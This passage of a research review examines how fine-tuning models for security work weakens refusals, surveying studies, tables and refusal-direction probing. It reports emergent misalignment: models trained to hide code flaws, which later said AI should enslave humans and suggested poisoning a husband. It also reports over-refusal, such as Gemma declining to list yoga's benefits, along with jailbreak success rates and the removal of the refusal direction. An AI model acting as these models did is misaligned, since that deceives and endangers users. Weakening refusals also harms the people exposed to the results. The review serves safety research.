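The follow-up paper also tested models with garak, an open-source NVIDIA program that sends a model thousands of prepared prompts and counts the failures. The paper's final version covers four models and seven of the ten OWASP risks. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of the prompt-injection tests before training and 68.7% afterwards.

An earlier version gives a full set of results for Llama 3 8B, based on 14,395 tests and averaged over five runs. The last column of this table shows the same model's DeepEval scores, each subtracted from 1 to make them comparable.

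| Risk | Number of garak tests | garak failures | DeepEval shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 8.6% → 63.2% | 8% → 65% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 370 | 15.4% → 55.6% | 16% → 60% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 11.8% → 69.5% | 12% → 68% |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.4% → 48.5% | 9% → 50% |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 12.8% → 61.8% | 13% → 60% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 20.0% → 61.9% | 18% → 65% |
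| Misinformation | 3,910 | 14.9% → 72.9% | 16% → 70% |

ElZemity and colleagues say that agreement between "two independent testing frameworks", DeepEval and garak, makes their results more reliable. No pair of figures is more than 4.4 points apart, although the frameworks tested for different things. For misinformation, DeepEval's tests covered problems such as false claims of expertise, while garak's covered false assertions and recommendations of software packages that do not exist. For disclosure of sensitive information, DeepEval tested whether personal data and hidden instructions could be extracted, while several of garak's tests had the model fill in missing words from published texts. Tests this different would normally disagree by more than a few points even on the same model, and the paper doesn't discuss why these did not.

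The garak results make it unlikely that the losses are a quirk of the attacks GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for DeepEval, because it did not write garak's prompts. But the same three researchers trained the models on the same dataset, so a fault in the training, such as damaging the models' ability to hold a conversation or starting from the wrong versions, would affect the results from both tools. A replication would need another team to train its own models, ideally from starting versions that anyone can identify.

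garak's categories also mix safety with accuracy. A model that recommends a non-existent software package has made a mistake, which matters to the user but has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. In the category for embedding weaknesses, which OWASP uses for flaws in how an application stores and retrieves text, some of the questions concerned prime numbers. The poisoning category is more informative because it includes requests to write malware alongside attempts to draw out toxic language. Even there, the malware requests closely resemble the training data, so a failure on them shows what the model learned and says little about spillover.

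### Training on defensive tasks

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, came closer to what a defensive team would do. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for three safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. They trained each adapter for three passes through 240 generated examples of authorised security work, which covered vulnerability triage, analysis of software patches and repair of vulnerable code.

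Their test set, SECURITY-AR, has 60 prompts that do not appear in the training data. Thirty are authorised security tasks, such as repairing code that lets an attacker alter a database query. Twenty are general tasks in arithmetic, logic, reading and following instructions. The remaining ten are harmful requests for unauthorised activity, worded broadly enough that even an answer would give little practical help. Isaac and Gervais scored the answers with fixed rules:

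- Refusal is the share of the 30 security tasks for which the answer contains a recognised phrase of refusal.
- The task score is the average share of required ideas that appear in the answers to the security tasks. An answer that mentions three of four required ideas scores 0.75.
- The general score applies the same method to the 20 general tasks.
- Spillover is the share of the ten harmful requests for which the model does not refuse and its answer reads like a procedure.

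The results below are averages across the three models. Isaac and Gervais also tried telling the unmodified models in a prompt that the work was authorised, and they trained a second set of adapters on 480 harmless general examples with no security content.

| Condition | Refusal | Task score | General score | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Starting models told the work is authorised | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
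| Adapter trained on general data | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Adapter trained on security data | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

The security adapter removed every refusal of a legitimate task and nearly doubled the task score, from 0.46 to 0.87. Most of that gain must have come from higher-scoring answers rather than from fewer refusals. If refused tasks scored zero, the starting models averaged about 0.46 / 0.83 = 0.55 on the tasks they answered. Answering every task equally well would have raised the overall score only to 0.55.

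It is harder to tell how much the answers improved. The task score rewards a model for mentioning the right ideas, and an adapter trained on generated examples of similar tasks could learn which ideas earn points. The general score also suggests this, because it rose from 0.74 to 0.83 with an adapter that was not trained on general tasks. Isaac and Gervais ran a stricter check on the 1.5-billion-weight model by asking it to repair four pieces of code and then testing the results. The starting model repaired one, and the model with the security adapter repaired two. This is consistent with a real gain in skill, but four tasks are too few to show how large it is.

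Spillover rose from 0.10 to 0.13 with the security adapter, or from three to four unsafe answers out of 30 (ten harmful requests to each of three models). One extra answer is weak evidence of any change. The largest model gave no unsafe answers with any adapter. When the researchers repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-weight model with three random seeds, spillover averaged 0.00 without the security adapter and 0.07 with it.

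The counts also seem to depend on details of the test. In a pilot on a subset of the same prompts, the unmodified 0.5-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to four of six harmful requests. In the main experiment, the three unmodified models together gave only three unsafe answers to the full set of ten. The same model's score must therefore have differed between the two runs by more than the security adapter appeared to change it.

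The adapter trained on general data raised spillover to 0.30 (nine of 30 answers), though its data contained no security material, and it barely reduced refusals of legitimate security work. The security adapter removed those unwanted refusals and kept most refusals of harmful requests. This is roughly what one would expect if security examples teach a model to distinguish more finely between legitimate and harmful requests. It does not fit the proximity account, which predicts more damage from data that resemble refused requests.

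But the comparison is not fair. The general dataset was twice as large, so at the same settings its adapter received 180 updates and the security adapter received 90. The scoring rule may have added to the difference. It counts any answer that does not refuse and reads like a procedure, and training on hundreds of general instructions may have made the models more likely to write in steps, even when the steps gave no real help. A fair test would use equal numbers of examples and have people read the answers.

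In the conditions that deliberately suppressed refusals, spillover ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The condition with the highest spillover rate raised the task score only to 0.50.

Telling the unmodified models that the work was authorised reduced refusals from 15 of 90 answers (17%) to 10 (11%). In Campbell and colleagues' defence competition, such claims were associated with more refusals. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and wording differed and five answers is a small margin. Trying a prompt first is still worthwhile for a team whose main complaint is over-refusal, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

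### Security data beside legal and engineering data

*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that CyberLLMInstruct lacks. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets. One was a set of 476 question-and-answer pairs about cyber threats. In the paper's example, a description of Android malware is followed by advice about installing anti-malware software, which suggests that the data are mostly defensive. The other five were a law dataset, an electrical engineering dataset, the general instructions in Alpaca, and two collections of harmful requests with answers that comply. To keep the amount of learning comparable, the researchers stopped each run when the model's loss reached 1.3.

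The researchers then attacked the models with three automated methods that search for wording likely to make a model comply with a harmful request. A separate classifier judged whether the model had complied. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks.

| Training data | Examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
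| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Legal | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests, first collection | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 4,994 | 61.7% |

For each of the three attacks, the published success rate was the same after training on security data as after training on legal data. The differences between any of the ordinary datasets are small. Allowing for rounding, every published rate is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests that each attack was tried on 80 requests. If so, the attacks succeeded 45 times out of 240 against the starting model, 52 times after security training and 48 times after engineering training. These figures only weakly support Pandey and colleagues' description of the security-trained model as more vulnerable, and they give no reason to think that security content was responsible.

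The result also has to do with how little the adapters learned. For the same model, Guo and colleagues saw damage from an adapter trained on 5,000 examples but not from one trained on 100. Training on 476 examples with an early stop is near the gentle end of that range. Scores on general tests barely changed either, with a standard test of knowledge across many subjects going from 68.01% to 67.98% after security training. This experiment did not measure any gain in security skill, and a team that trains harder to gain more skill might do more damage.

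Pandey and colleagues looked for properties of the training data that correlated with attack success. The correlation was 0.71 for toxic language in the prompts and 0.70 for toxic language in the answers, and it was similar for longer answers. With only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, these correlations may just reflect that training on harmful answers makes a model give harmful answers. Malware reports and phishing messages may well score as toxic, so the results could be a warning for security teams, but they don't show that training on a hostile email quoted in a defensive exercise has the same effect.

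The attacks covered several kinds of harm, including cybercrime, drugs and manipulation. Comparing these categories would help test the proximity account, which predicts that security training weakens refusals of cybercrime most. Pandey and colleagues report that vulnerability varied considerably between categories. However, the 80 requests were spread over five categories, an average of only 16 each, so a few unusual requests could produce such variation.

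### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably the content of the training data. CyberLLMInstruct pairs requests about attacks with instructions for carrying them out, while the other security datasets pair code and threat reports with repairs and countermeasures. In experiments by Pandey and colleagues, two harmful collections did far more damage than any ordinary dataset to the same kind of model under the same stopping rule, even though each was less than a tenth the size of CyberLLMInstruct. ElZemity and colleagues also found that the losses largely disappeared when they reworded CyberLLMInstruct to add warnings and legal limits, which suggests that the answers matter as well as the topics.

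The amount of training differed almost as much. Training on CyberLLMInstruct's 54,928 pairs for three passes, with 16 examples per update, takes 10,299 updates. Isaac and Gervais trained their security adapter for 90 updates, with a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) a quarter as large. If the forgetting account is right, this difference alone could produce a large gap in damage, whatever the data were about. Nobody has trained the same model on equal amounts of pseudo-malicious, defensive and unrelated data. ElZemity and colleagues list as future work experiments with different sizes and categories of security data, which would answer part of the question.

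Without a comparison on unrelated data, it is impossible to tell how much of the safety damage from CyberLLMInstruct is due to its security content. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 models that its researchers fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. If ElZemity and colleagues had trained their models on 54,928 examples unrelated to security, the safety scores might also have fallen, though perhaps not as far.

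The studies also measured safety differently. DeepEval and garak mostly sent models hostile or disguised prompts and mixed refusals with toxic language, leaked data and factual errors. Pandey and colleagues searched for wording that would defeat a refusal, while Isaac and Gervais used plain requests. A modest weakening could show up under attack but not in plain requests, since a model that still refuses a plain request may be easier to persuade with different wording. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the effect of LoRA training on safety depends on the model, the data, the measure and when training stops. In those experiments, models generally became less safe during the first two passes through the data and then improved, and one ended up safer than it began. It is therefore risky to compare a score after three passes in one laboratory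 with a score after an early stop in another.

The small effects need as much caution as the large ones. Ten harmful requests are too few to show that the security adapter is safe. If the true rate of unsafe answers had doubled from 10% to 20%, we would expect six unsafe answers out of 30, and getting only four would not be unusual. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Those that Isaac and Gervais trained have at most 3 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model showed less spillover than the smaller models in its family, but that does not establish a trend that extends to the much larger open-weight models that security teams can now run.

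None of these experiments properly tests whether a model stays within its authorised scope. The Kent results include an "excessive agency" column, but garak's 60 tests in that category used two ways of injecting commands into other software. DeepEval's tests covered permissions and autonomy in conversation, but gave the model no systems to access. SECURITY-AR has no agents or tools, and its ten harmful requests test refusal. There is almost as little evidence on prompt injection in the narrower sense of instructions hidden in a log or document, because the Kent scores combine it with jailbreaks. A security team that wants an agent to read an intruder's files and run commands on live machines would have to test for itself whether the model stays in scope and resists hidden instructions.

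## Experiments that train models on harmless tasks or insecure code

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are unrelated to security. Since 2023, researchers have seen this with general instructions, school mathematics and other harmless material. In other experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some began to make malicious remarks in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The results suggest that the topic of the data matters less than whether the model would have refused the training requests and whether the training answers harm the person asking.

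### Ordinary instructions

Later work on harmless data starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 Chat and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmless data came from Alpaca and Dolly, which are similar collections of instructions, and, for Llama only, from LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

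The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
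| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0.0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers trained and tested with each dataset's own system prompt. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. Harmless data did much less damage, but models trained on Alpaca still fully answered between a sixth and a third of these requests.

Training settings also affected refusals. On the same Alpaca data, Llama generally lost more refusals with a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). More passes through the data did not always reduce refusals further.

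In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly. If a security team trained a model on malware reports and its refusals of malware requests weakened more than the rest, that would not by itself show that the reports were responsible, because training on Alpaca produces the same pattern.

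Both models are now old, but later experiments have found the same problem elsewhere. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code, and each kind of training made harmful requests succeed more often. In the 100-example experiments by Guo and colleagues, refusals fell sharply while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%, so a team that checked only whether its model still answered questions well could easily miss the drop in refusals.

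### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Even harmless training examples may make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for the examples responsible by scoring how closely each one's gradient aligns with the gradient of unsafe answers, which indicates how similarly the two would change the model's weights. When the researchers tested the method on insecure code and closely matched secure code, it ranked the insecure example higher in up to 86.5% of random pairs containing one of each. They also removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. The method requires samples of the unsafe answers, so a team has to know which failure it is looking for.

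Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) instead consider how the starting model would have responded to each training request. They trained adapters on harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary harmless answers. An automated content filter flagged none of these examples. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests, and another model scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after training on harmful ones.

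A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the initial refusals. The team made four training sets with the same 100 answers. The sets differed in how often the starting model refused the requests:

| Requests refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The starting model scored 1.01. Each row comes from a single training run, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.72 may be noise, but the overall rise is hard to attribute to noise. The two-opening example in the theory section also predicts this rise.

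Training a model on requests it initially refused did not always make it much less likely to refuse other harmful requests, however. In another comparison, the starting model refused 91% of the requests in one training set and 94% in a second. After training on the first set, the model failed to refuse 69% of the harmful test requests, compared with only 5% after training on the second. The requests in the second set shared a superficial feature, and the model could learn to answer requests with that feature without changing how it treated others.

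Security datasets probably contain many requests that a model would refuse before fine-tuning, such as the hardening tasks in Campbell and colleagues' defence competition. Training a model to answer them could weaken its refusals generally, but security vocabulary could also act as the shared feature and limit the change to security work. The SECURITY-AR results fit the second possibility, since the security adapter caused less spillover than the general one, though the counts were very small. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not train on security data, and they say they cannot tell in advance whether a given dataset contains such a shortcut.

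A team can at least run its training requests through the starting model and count the refusals. If there are almost none, this mechanism should do little harm. A high count is a reason to test the finished adapter more carefully, even if a content filter finds nothing wrong with the data.

### Code with undisclosed flaws

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues described a different kind of failure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on about 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary Python code, such as a function to copy a file, and received code with a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

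The trained models wrote insecure code, as expected. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers found the models' other harmful responses by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When asked for ratings, the model gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values 40. It refused to provide a napalm recipe. But when the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

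Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers but had fixed the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved. Unmodified GPT-4o and models trained on secure code written for the same requests almost never gave such answers.

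The researchers also compared the code-trained model with one fine-tuned simply to comply with harmful requests. The compliance-trained model would answer a question about building a bomb, but it gave malicious answers to innocuous questions, such as what it would wish for, much less often than the code-trained model. Complying with harmful requests and giving malicious answers to harmless questions are therefore at least partly separate failures. A test containing only harmful requests could miss the second failure, because the code-trained model might refuse to give a napalm recipe but suggest antifreeze as a poison to someone asking for marriage advice.

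Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the malicious answers appear because training erodes earlier alignment, not because the model learns new behaviour, much as the forgetting account would suggest. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, training on insecure code made a malicious sentence about as probable as it had been in the pretrained version. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o without refusal training became misaligned about as much as the ordinary version after both were trained on bad advice. The effect therefore does not require erosion of refusals, though training could still have eroded other habits of a helpful assistant. The OpenAI team also traced the misbehaviour to particular internal features.

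Their bad advice covered eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Incorrect answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by another team in which harmful security data had a stronger effect than insecure code. The accuracy of training answers is therefore a safety matter for security teams. A dataset full of plausible but wrong advice about patching may be riskier than one that accurately describes ransomware. However, the datasets in these experiments were deliberately wrong throughout, so the results do not show that a few honest mistakes would have the same effect.

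### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues included a control that is directly relevant to security training. They kept every insecure answer from the main dataset but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not show the broad misbehaviour when asked the study's usual questions.

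Since the answers were identical, exposure to vulnerable code cannot by itself explain the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misbehaviour depends on what the answer implies about the assistant. Giving code with hidden flaws to a user who wants working code looks malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is ordinary help, which a model can learn without becoming less well-meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teacher's requests did learn the task, writing insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

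The security-class control can also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class data and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the class requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the rewording alone was not responsible. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* also found some misaligned answers from security-class models after adding a single line about teaching a cybersecurity class, which had no such effect on the starting model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which those trained on the security-class data did worse than the starting model, but better than those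 trained on code with undisclosed flaws.

If an answer in a security dataset contains an exploit or a deliberate flaw, the request should ask for it and give its true purpose. Training a model to answer a plain request for a login page with one that has a security flaw teaches it to deceive the user. The same page is much less of a problem if the request asks for the flaw and includes the reason, such as testing whether a scanner can find it.

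The control provides much less evidence about refusals. It measured malicious answers to innocent questions, and a model could give none of these while still writing ransomware for anyone who says it is for a class. Training on thousands of requests that each give a good reason and receive full help might even teach the model to accept any stated reason, which would help an attacker who is willing to lie. Betley and colleagues did not set out to test this. A fair test would include requests whose stated purpose is implausible or whose action is harmful whatever the purpose, and check whether the model still refuses them.

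The insecure-code dataset is also not typical of defensive security data. Most triage and repair examples point out or fix flaws, so they are closer to the secure-code control, which produced no broad misbehaviour. In a small direct check, Pandey and colleagues tested their adapters, including the one trained on security data, for toxicity, dishonesty, gender bias and similar traits, and found little sign of emergent misalignment. This is mildly reassuring, but the model had only 8 billion weights, and models of that size rarely show the effect even after training on insecure code.

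### Replications and limits

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest replication. They trained rank-32 adapters on secure and insecure code for 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights, and had each model complete 240 neutral sentences three times. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, which separates the effect of the flaws from the general effect of fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) met this criterion in both training runs, and three more models met it in one of the two. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, which they trained separately.

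Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the amount of misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting lower alignment after insecure-code training in four large models, including the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5, although it used the same eight hand-picked questions as the original study. Smaller models can also be affected, since Betley and colleagues found a pronounced effect in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model. Still, a security team can't assume that a much larger model will stay aligned after training just because a small trial model did.

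The misalignment usually appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight of about 40 updates, but was not yet significantly more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. OpenAI does not give customers access to models partway through training, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

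Early stopping does not always prevent misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the task learning. Their test includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with reckless medical advice far more than with Python code. Harmful security advice might overlap with these questions too.

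Standard questions can also fail to reveal remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the same change in format raised the rate from below 2.1% to 43.3%. When insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were still misaligned in the Python format.

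Later training on good data reduces misalignment but may not eliminate it. The OpenAI team reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation and brought the misalignment rate on standard questions close to zero. In the coding format, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned, which is low but about ten times the rate on the standard questions. Most prompts given to a security adapter will look like its training data, so a test that uses only general conversation could miss the setting where misbehaviour is most likely.

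### Narrow training in a vision-language model

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked for a similar effect in a model that reads images. They trained adapters for the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples from a dataset that pairs photographs of faces with questions and racist answers. The data were openly harmful, so the experiment did not test the effect of harmless fine-tuning.

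The tests used 150 general text prompts and 250 questions about everyday images, none of them about racial stereotypes. The model answered each one three times, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. Gulati and Raval kept only the highest of the three ratings, so the scores are higher than a typical answer would get.

| Adapter rank | Text prompts | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
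| 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |
| 256 | – | 71.38 |

Before training, the model scored 1.37 on the image questions. Misalignment rose with adapter rank but levelled off on image questions above rank 128. This does not show that a low rank is safe, because even at rank 8 the image score was far above the starting level. The researchers also used the same learning rate and number of examples at every rank, so the higher-rank adapters may have learned the racist answers more thoroughly. A fairer comparison would train the adapters until they had all learned the task equally well.

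The gap at rank 8 is the most useful result for planning tests, because someone who used only text prompts would have judged that adapter harmless. The training examples all contained an image, so this may be another case of misbehaviour that appears mainly when the input resembles the training data. A security model that reads screenshots would therefore need tests with screenshots.

Gulati and Raval also diluted the racist examples with harmless ones at rank 128. The score was 39.12 when 10% of the data were harmful and 70.71 when all of them were, and they conclude that a small share of bad data causes most of the harm. But the paper also gives 39.12, with the same margin of error, for the rank-8 adapter trained only on harmful data. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so one of the two figures may be a copying error, and neither is reliable until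 someone checks. Although the paper's title refers to agents, the model only answered questions. It had no tools and no limits on its actions to respect, so the experiment doesn't show whether narrow training would make an agent exceed its authorised scope.

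## Evidence from inside the model

After fine-tuning, a model may answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers look at activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. After fine-tuning on harmless data, models mostly seem to recognise the harm and answer anyway. Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on an adapter trained for security work, so any conclusions here about security adapters are inferred from other models.

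A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information gathered at one token. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token (4,096 numbers long in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. An adapter changes some of the matrices that the heads and feed-forward blocks use. It also affects later parts of the model that it isn't attached to, because it changes their input.

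### Correlations, probes and interventions

The weakest kind of evidence is a correlation, where some internal measurement changes along with refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. As attacks on the model became more successful, harmful prompts activated its refusal-related directions less, and the directions themselves shifted. They conclude that damage to this structure explains the lost refusals. They may well be right, but the measurements would look the same if a change elsewhere in the model caused both the damage and the lost refusals.

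A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. An accurate probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Accuracy on the prompts used for training can be misleading. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts to separate questions that are politically sensitive in China from similar questions that are not. The probes were 100% accurate on those prompts, but so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a classifier with thousands of input values can split 48 examples almost any way. On prompts held back from training, the probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, or chance, while those trained on the correct labels scored between 73% and 100%.

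In an intervention, researchers change a component and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This is the only one of the three methods that tests cause and effect, though a component may have more than one function. When Frank suppressed the direction for political sensitivity in four models, three gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, described the wrong historical event in 39% of its answers, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. In that model, the direction apparently encoded facts about the topic as well as the tendency to censor it.

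### The refusal direction as a measuring instrument

The best-known internal component of refusal is a direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, just before it began to answer. The refusal direction is the normalised difference between the two averages:

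r̂ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

- μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the mean activations on the two sets of instructions, at the same layer and token position.
- The double bars stand for length, so r̂ has length one and records only a direction.

Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

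A team can use the same direction to measure an adapter's effect without changing the model. For each request x, it calculates the projection p(x) = r̂ · h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer and position. This measures how far the activation points along the refusal direction. The team then compares the average projection with the adapter off and on, using the same requests both times, preferably ones it did not use to calculate r̂.

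Suppose the average projection in the starting model is 7.0 for harmful requests and 1.0 for harmless ones, a gap of 6.0. With the adapter on, the averages are 3.5 and 1.0, so the gap has shrunk to 2.5, or 42% of its original size. It has shrunk because harmful requests now look more like harmless ones just before the model answers. Averages of 7.0 and 4.5 would also give a gap of 2.5, but in that case harmless requests would have moved towards refusal, and the team should expect more over-refusal. The team therefore needs to look at both averages as well as the gap.

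The separation also depends on the spread of the projections. If their standard deviation rose from 1.0 to 1.3 in this example, the gap would fall from 6.0 standard deviations to 1.9, or 32% of the original separation.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* applies this measurement to its 138 models, most of which had rank-16 adapters. In models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points, the refusal direction kept a median of 43% of its original separation after accounting for spread, compared with 88% in the other models. The same study used a probe trained on the starting model to score individual requests, on a scale where the starting model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. One adapted Llama 3.1 complied with a request for tools that scrape email addresses, and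 the score for that request had dropped from 0.65 to 0.01. The model still refused a request about stealing personal information, which had a score that stayed near 1.

In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the probe's reading had already lost half its separation after 25 of 200 updates, when compliance had risen less than half as much as it eventually would. A team might therefore be able to use the probe to detect weakening refusals before refusal tests show much change.

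Among versions of the same starting model, a smaller separation went with more harmful compliance, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. The separation cannot be converted into a refusal rate, however, because the level of compliance that went with a given separation differed between models. Some versions of Qwen3-32B kept 57–76% of the separation, yet their compliance with harmful requests rose by 11 to 20 percentage points. Five versions of Gemma 3 kept only 42–50%, and their compliance rose by at most 8 points. In the invented example, a team could say that an adapter that leaves a gap of 2.5 has probably done more harm than one that leaves 5.0 on the same model, but not how many harmful requests the model would answer with either adapter.

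As a control, the researchers trained a probe to detect whether a request was longer than usual, which has nothing to do with harm. Just before the answer, this probe also lost separation, keeping 58% in models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Fine-tuning apparently disturbs many kinds of information at this position, but the harmfulness reading follows refusals much more closely.

A team should calculate r̂ from its own starting model and keep it fixed. A direction from another model is useless. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B and found that it was almost perpendicular to that model's own. A direction recalculated with the adapter on would shift with the change that the team wants to detect. Recalculating can still show whether the refusal direction itself has moved. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama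 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversation, and recalculated the direction during training. It moved in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

The number of prompts used can greatly change the measured similarity between two directions. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, Frank got a cosine similarity of 0.83 between the political and safety directions of a model called Yi, which suggested that they were nearly the same. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06, so they were almost unrelated. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

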